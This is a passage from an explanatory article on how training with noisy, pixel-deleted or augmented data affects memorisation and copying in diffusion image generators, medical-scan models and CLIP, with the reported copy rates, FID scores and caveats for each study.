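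*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) describes earlier work showing that, with enough data, two denoisers trained on separate sets of images become almost identical and generate new pictures. In the simplified setting of *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a denoiser can memorise the whole training set once it has at least as many parameters as there are training examples.

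The CelebA models copied common-looking faces earlier in training than unusual ones, whereas classifiers' memorisation scores are highest for atypical images. The two measures aren't equivalent, because similar pictures can teach a classifier the right label for an image without supplying its exact pixels.

An attacker can still identify which images were in the training set when a model is trained with fresh noise. Pang and colleagues did this for diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and COCO by examining how each image would change the model's weights. Their attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, though it requires full access to the model.

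### Training without clean originals

A generator trained without clean images has less to copy. In *Ambient Diffusion*, Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023) deleted a random share of the pixels in every image before training. During training, they deleted another 10% of the remaining pixels, added the usual diffusion noise, and scored the network on every pixel left by the first deletion. Because the network's input did not show which missing pixels would be scored, the network had to fill in all of them.

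This reduced image quality, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better. On CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of the CelebA face dataset, FID rose from 3.3 with complete images to 6.1 with 60% of the pixels deleted and 25.5 with 90% deleted. On CIFAR-10, deleting only 20% raised it from 1.9 to 11.7.

Daras and colleagues tested copying by training DeepFloyd IF, an existing diffusion model, further on 3,000 celebrity faces. After ordinary training, the model often produced near-identical copies of the training images. When they deleted 80% of the pixels in those images before training, the generated faces were less similar to the training images, and they saw no near-copies. They report the distribution of similarities rather than a copying rate, and make no strict privacy claim.

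Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, extended the approach to images with Gaussian noise. Suppose the only available version of an image is $x_n$, which contains noise of level $\sigma_n$. The program adds more noise to reach a higher level $\sigma_t$ and gives the result, $x_t$, to the network. The loss then compares a mixture of the network's output and its input with the noisy copy:

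$$\Big\|\frac{\sigma_t^2-\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,h(x_t,\sigma_t)+\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,x_t-x_n\Big\|^2$$

If $\sigma_n=1$ and $\sigma_t=2$, the total noise variance is 4, of which the program added 3. On average, the added noise therefore accounts for three quarters of the difference between $x_t$ and the clean image. A network that learns to remove the added noise can estimate the clean image by making its correction a third larger.

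This works only at noise levels above $\sigma_n$. For lower levels, a second loss trains the network to make predictions that agree on average across successive steps of generation. This loss lengthens training, but the generated images were blurry without it.

Daras and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a large text-to-image model, on photographs of faces. They added the noise to SDXL's compressed representation of each image rather than to its pixels. At a noise level of 0.85, with the original signal scaled down to about 53%, image quality was comparable to that of clean training. The model also reproduced training images less closely when restoring heavily noised versions of them. Daras and colleagues again plot similarities but give no copying rate. In preliminary experiments with fewer than 100 images, the part of the method for higher noise levels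 did not work.

### Why the target decides the outcome

Whether noise limits copying depends on whether it also affects the target and whether it stays the same throughout training. The table shows what each method would reproduce if a completely flexible network fitted its training data perfectly.

| Training method | Input | Target | What a perfect fit reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with noise augmentation | Image with fresh noise | Label | The label |
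| Ordinary diffusion model | Image with fresh noise | Clean image | The clean image |
| Ambient training with one fixed noisy copy | Noisy copy plus fresh noise | The noisy copy | The noisy copy |
| Ambient training with a new noisy copy on every pass | Noisy copy plus fresh noise | The new noisy copy | The clean image |

If the program draws a new noisy copy each time it uses an image, the noise in the targets averages out, and the best denoiser is again the weighted average of clean training images, as the last row shows. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, therefore create each noisy copy once, before training starts. Noise augmentation instead draws new noise each time.

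Training on a fixed noisy copy of an image protects the original only if the noise is strong enough to obscure it. At σ = 0.1, a noisy photograph is still easy to recognise, so a generator that reproduced the noisy copy would reveal most of the original.

### Combining noisy and clean training

Shah and colleagues train a diffusion model on fixed noisy copies of images at high noise levels and on clean images at low noise levels. A diffusion model determines the overall structure of a picture early in generation, when the noise level is high, and adds fine detail later, when it is low. The researchers therefore expect the model to copy details without copying whole pictures.

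Their theoretical argument adapts Feldman's work on classifiers, in which memorising a rare example helps because it may represent a whole group of similar images. Strong noise makes different groups hard to tell apart, so rare groups merge with common ones and memorising rare examples helps less. At low noise, the groups stay distinct and some memorisation remains useful.

Shah and colleagues trained models from scratch on small sets of faces from FFHQ, a standard portrait dataset. "Copies" is the percentage of generated images above the similarity threshold that the researchers associate with exact copies.

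| Training images | Measure | Ordinary | Deleted pixels only | Noisy images only | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Copies | 47.9 | 30.3 | 10.6 | 29.9 |
| 300 | FID | 16.2 | 23.4 | 27.9 | 15.1 |
| 1,000 | Copies | 33.9 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | FID | 12.3 | 15.7 | 25.6 | 11.3 |
| 3,000 | Copies | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 3,000 | FID | 6.4 | 7.4 | 16.3 | 6.5 |

Training only on noisy images reduced copying most but made image quality much worse. The combined method kept the quality of ordinary training, and with 1,000 images it produced less than a quarter as many copies. On CIFAR-10, the share of near-exact copies fell from 56.6% to 9.6% with 300 training images and from 43.4% to 26.3% with 1,000. With 3,000 images, ordinary training already produced hardly any near-exact copies on either dataset.

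If the noise level that separates the two stages is too low, nearly all of generation works as in an ordinary model. If it is too high, the stage trained on clean images covers so much of generation that it can reproduce whole pictures.

The method still depends on the denoisers learning imperfectly. If both were ideal, the first would produce the noisy copy of some training image, and the second would remove the noise and return the original, unless the noise was strong enough that the copy could have come from another photograph. Shah and colleagues argue that noisy copies are harder for networks to memorise because noise can't be compressed. They acknowledge that they have no complete analysis of the method and no privacy guarantee.

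The similarity score compares whole images, so it may also miss smaller copied details. A new face could count as original even if the pixel arrangement of its skin texture was copied from a training photograph.

The later paper *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) uses ambient training to learn from low-quality and synthetic images, not to prevent copying.

### Augmentation in medical image generators

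Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, found less copying with data augmentation, though the augmentation was probably flips and rotations rather than added noise. They trained a diffusion model on 242 small volumes cut from heart scans of 65 patients. They then generated 1,000 new volumes, used a separate network to find the closest match to each training volume, and judged by eye which matches were copies. The model had memorised 59% of its training volumes without augmentation and 41% with it.

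They don't list the augmentations, but they count flipped and rotated versions as copies because augmentation can produce them. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up by an overlapping team, specifies flips and rotations of up to 5 degrees, each applied with 50% probability. Like all diffusion models, those in both studies trained with fresh Gaussian noise at every step, with or without augmentation, so the 59% occurred despite that noise.

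The table gives the follow-up's results in per cent for the type of model that radiologists rated best overall.

| Dataset | Training images memorised, without / with augmentation | Generated images that were copies, without / with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Heart CT, 242 volumes | 40.5 / 36.0 | 83.1 / 76.3 |
| Knee MRI, 904 volumes | 48.2 / 27.1 | 87.4 / 61.5 |
| Brain MRI, 1,000 volumes | 30.8 / 6.3 | 51.0 / 6.4 |
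| X-ray, 10,000 images | 32.6 / 5.6 | 54.5 / 7.3 |

The reduction on X-rays may be larger than it looks. In a separate check, the copy detector flagged 5.9% of X-rays that the model had never trained on, so many of the remaining 5.6% could be false alarms. The brain-scan result needs more caution, because augmentation led to unrealistic images, which may partly explain why fewer scans matched real patients.

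Copies from the augmented model also lost some small details, such as the letter "L" in the corner of several X-rays, which was blurred. Dar and colleagues suggest that the model averaged over different versions of each image. Flips and rotations move or mirror such a letter, but pixel noise leaves it in place.

### Text prompts and CLIP

In text-to-image models, the prompt can cause the model to copy a training image, and adding noise to the training images does little to prevent this. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned pictures, their method lowered the average similarity between generated images and their nearest training images only from 0.378 to 0.373. An existing method that targets the text lowered it to 0.208, and the two combined lowered it to 0.192.

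*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces the copying of training images to the text embedding, CLIP's numerical representation of the prompt. Changing the parts of the embedding that represent padding and the end of the text greatly reduced copying without harming image quality.

CLIP can also memorise its training data. Memorisation here means learning the link between a particular image and its caption, since CLIP doesn't generate images. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured how much better a model matched an image with its caption when that pair had been in its training set. The measure is modelled on Feldman's memorisation score. Pairs with wrong or vague captions scored highest.

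Wang and colleagues trained CLIP models on COCO and added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings just before comparing them with the image embeddings. They did not add noise to pixels. They also tried replacing the original photographs with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the captions. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple ImageNet classifier trained on CLIP's image features.

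| Change during training | Average memorisation score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| Text noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.428 | 64.0% |
| Text noise, 0.15 | 0.417 | 65.3% |
| Text noise, 0.30 | 0.447 | 61.5% |
| Text noise, 1.00 | 0.504 | 51.9% |
| One generated image per caption | 0.428 | 64.0% |
| Five generated images, one caption | 0.424 | 64.6% |
| Original image, five captions | 0.423 | 64.9% |
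| Five generated images, five captions | 0.417 | 64.8% |

The best text noise, $\mathcal N(0,0.15)$, lowered the memorisation score by about 5% and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Stronger noise raised the score and lowered accuracy, so more noise does not always reduce memorisation. Part of the rise in the score could come from scaling. Wang and colleagues divide the scores by their range in each dataset, so a change in the most extreme pairs can shift the average even if most pairs stay the same.

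Varying the images worked almost as well as varying the captions. The differences are small, with reported uncertainties of 0.8 to 1.0 points in accuracy. Wang and colleagues also removed 6,000 badly captioned examples when they used five generated images with one caption, which could have lowered the score. Generated images also change the objects, layout and background, so their effect doesn't show what pixel noise would do.
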